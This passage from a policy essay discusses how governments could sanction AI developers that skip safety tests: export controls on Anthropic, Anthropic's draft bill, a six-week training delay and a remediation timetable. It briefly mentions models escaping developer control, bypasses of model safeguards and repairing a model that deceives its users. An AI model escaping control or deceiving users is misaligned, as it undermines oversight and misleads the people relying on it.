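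The episode also suggests that officials are sometimes willing to impose severe penalties. They acted against one of the country's most important AI companies three days after the release. They may have done so because the order formally applied only to foreigners, or because they saw a threat to national security. They might not have acted over a missed test that had not yet led to any known danger.

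The controls had serious faults as a model for graduated sanctions, though. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that they had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's work with Anthropic as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A developer could not have worked out from this what would trigger a suspension or what would end one, and managers cannot be deterred from a breach if they do not know what counts as one. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass of a model's safeguards.

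### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months later, on October 16, *Politico* published Anthropic's own draft proposal for a formal power to block models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

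The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for the order. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. A suspension of that length would cost Brackwell about $616 million if the model brought in 10 percent of its revenue. Outside evaluators would assess each covered developer's models every 180 days and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

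Critics objected most to what the government would have to prove. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Evaluators would need no licence, and the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a model would probably become harder than it is now.

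Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials never use the power, and said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that the June controls had already worked that way, but without any proper procedure.

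After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it. But the legal standard in Anthropic's draft would not work well when a developer misses a condition of cover. Two weeks after Larkfield's release, nobody knows whether its model is dangerous, because nobody has tested it. The department could hardly prove an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, so the lack of a test would protect Larkfield from the order. The banking agencies' 2026 rule on unsafe practices has a similar weakness. A backstop could avoid this problem by making the missed test the ground for a restriction. If Congress had passed Anthropic's draft, though, it might need to write an exception for restrictions that developers accept in return for cover.

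Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for a broader power. In an essay published on November 30, he wrote that the government should be able to block the commercial release, internal training or internal use of models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He also asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). An "unacceptable" risk is easier to show than an "imminent" one, but officials and developers would still disagree about which risks are unacceptable.

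### A six-week training delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but discloses that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

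The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will have very little effect on what AI can do. Lifland reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues, so it can use the time to prepare a better run.

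Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. One group, using a forecasting model, estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are medians with very wide ranges, and the group itself wants a much longer pause. Still, they suggest that which activity is restricted matters more than how long the restriction lasts.

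A release ban's small effect on research is partly an advantage for a backstop. The delay would be meant to take away Larkfield's gain and give it time for repairs, and a ban could do both while its researchers kept working. But delaying a release would probably do little to slow the development of dangerous models, if that were also the government's aim.

Anthropic's decision also suggests that a leading developer can bear a delay of several weeks. The evidence is limited because Anthropic chose the timing and the delay had not ended by early December. A company forced to delay just before a launch would lose more and have less reason to use the time well.

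### A remediation plan for Larkfield

Banking deadlines would be too slow for an AI developer. A bank and its supervisor can take 105 days to prepare and review a capital restoration plan. By then, Larkfield could have won or lost a race whose leaders are a few months apart, and it might have replaced the untested model with another. The June controls had a more suitable timetable, with Fable 5 returning 22 days after its release.

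The table gives a possible timetable for Larkfield, counted from the day the government notifies it of the breach. A surcharge and a ban on new high-risk uses would begin on that day.

| Deadline | What Larkfield must do | What follows automatically if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Submit a plan | It may not take new customers |
| Day 30 | Complete the missing test | It may not release its next model, and it loses a third of its guarantee |
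| Day 60 | Show that it has repaired its release process | It must withdraw the untested model and loses the rest of its guarantee |
| Day 90 | Comply with everything outstanding | The government must begin exclusion |

The plan would explain who approved the release and why nobody stopped it, and commit Larkfield to a repair that somebody else could check, such as release software that withholds a model until an independent laboratory has entered a certificate. A promise to strengthen the company's safety culture would not be enough. The government would have a week to accept or reject the plan. As in banking, it could accept only a realistic plan that did not add to the risk, so Larkfield could not staff the missing test by moving people from security.

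If Larkfield ran the test and the model failed, the government would know, rather than suspect, that the model had a dangerous capability. The timetable would no longer be appropriate, and Larkfield would have to withdraw the model or restrict its use immediately.

A verifier chosen by the government would confirm each step. Checking one test and one release process should take far less work than METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic. Deadlines would depend on the fault. A developer can close an open network connection in an hour, but repairing a model that deceives its users might take months. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for bypasses of a model's safeguards. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could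 find it. A backstop could set shorter deadlines for higher scores, as the nuclear regulator responds to worse colour ratings with closer inspection.

The financial guarantee should be larger than what Larkfield could earn by ignoring the plan. If Brackwell were in the same position, and the untested model brought in an extra $417 million a month, a guarantee of $1.25 billion would cover three months of that revenue. Depositing the money for three months would cost Brackwell about $19 million, assuming the same 6-point gap between business returns and government bonds used earlier for collateral. Brackwell would therefore lose relatively little if it carried out its plan, but would forfeit the much larger deposit if it didn't. Larkfield might instead provide a bank's promise to pay. If a larger company controlled Larkfield, that company would sign the guarantee, as a bank's parent does. The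 guarantee would have to be separate from the money Larkfield needed for its retention, or forfeiting it would leave less for victims.

The government would lift the restrictions when Larkfield completed the plan, but would keep checking its next two releases to prevent it from complying just long enough to satisfy inspectors. If Larkfield missed a second test in that period, it would return to the step it had reached before.

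These deadlines would also bind the government. If the government could not find a laboratory within 30 days, Larkfield would miss its deadline through no fault of its own. The authority would need verifiers under contract before the first breach, and a rule pausing the deadlines for any delay the authority caused.

### Published weights, foreign rivals and dependent customers

Larkfield can withdraw its model because customers reach it through Larkfield's own computers. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it. A recall order like the one in the EU law could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Stolen weights could not be retrieved either. A developer that publishes its weights would need the test certificate and the guarantee before publication, because later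 penalties could affect only its money and its next model.

Another objection is that restrictions help foreign competitors. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a one-month delay would equal between a twelfth and a sixth of it. But other American companies could keep releasing models while Larkfield waited, and Larkfield's own research would continue. The danger to sales is greater. Mowshowitz argues that the June controls permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. It is too early to call the damage permanent, but a foreign hospital has reason to hesitate to build its systems on a model that another government may switch off without warning. A published timetable that applied equally to domestic and foreign customers would make such a hospital less hesitant.

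Public bodies may also need the model. The government faced this problem in June, after it cut off partners that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in important software. GovCon Wire reports that American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access. Such exemptions protect the public, but if Larkfield's hospitals, banks and unemployment agency all received one, the company would keep most of its revenue.

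A better solution would be to move customers to the last version that passed its test. Anthropic already does something similar with individual requests. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. The conditions of cover could require each developer to keep its previous tested version available for, say, six months after a new release. The hospitals would keep the service, though they would lose some quality and software adjusted to the new model might need changes. Officials could then order a withdrawal without first deciding which customers were essential.

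### The developer's right to a hearing

A company that loses hundreds of millions of dollars to a government order should be able to contest it, because officials can make mistakes or use their power to halt models against a company they dislike for other reasons. But a hearing takes time to prepare, and the untested model stays in use in the meantime.

American law often allows the government to act before a hearing if one follows soon enough. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of an indicted bank president before he had a hearing. The automatic restrictions in prompt corrective action also start without a hearing. Workplace safety law, which Cimino gave as a model for Anthropic's draft, requires officials to go to court, but Mowshowitz points out that they can get a temporary order without warning the employer.

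The process a developer gets before a restriction starts should depend on what is in dispute and how much harm a mistake would do. One document can show whether Larkfield had a certificate on the day of release, so a ban on new customers could begin at once, with a hearing within perhaps ten days and compensation if the government turned out to be wrong. Withdrawing a model because officials believe it is dangerous requires a much harder judgment and disrupts many more people. A judge should decide first in those cases, unless the danger is immediate, and should weigh both the harm of leaving the model on sale and the harm of removing it.

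Developers could also agree to the restrictions when they join the backstop. The government would then be enforcing terms Larkfield had accepted, so Larkfield could dispute whether it had broken them but not the government's power to act. This argument from consent is strong if joining is voluntary. If the law forces every leading developer to join, courts would probably treat the restrictions like any other regulation, and Congress would have to write the triggers, deadlines and appeals into the statute.
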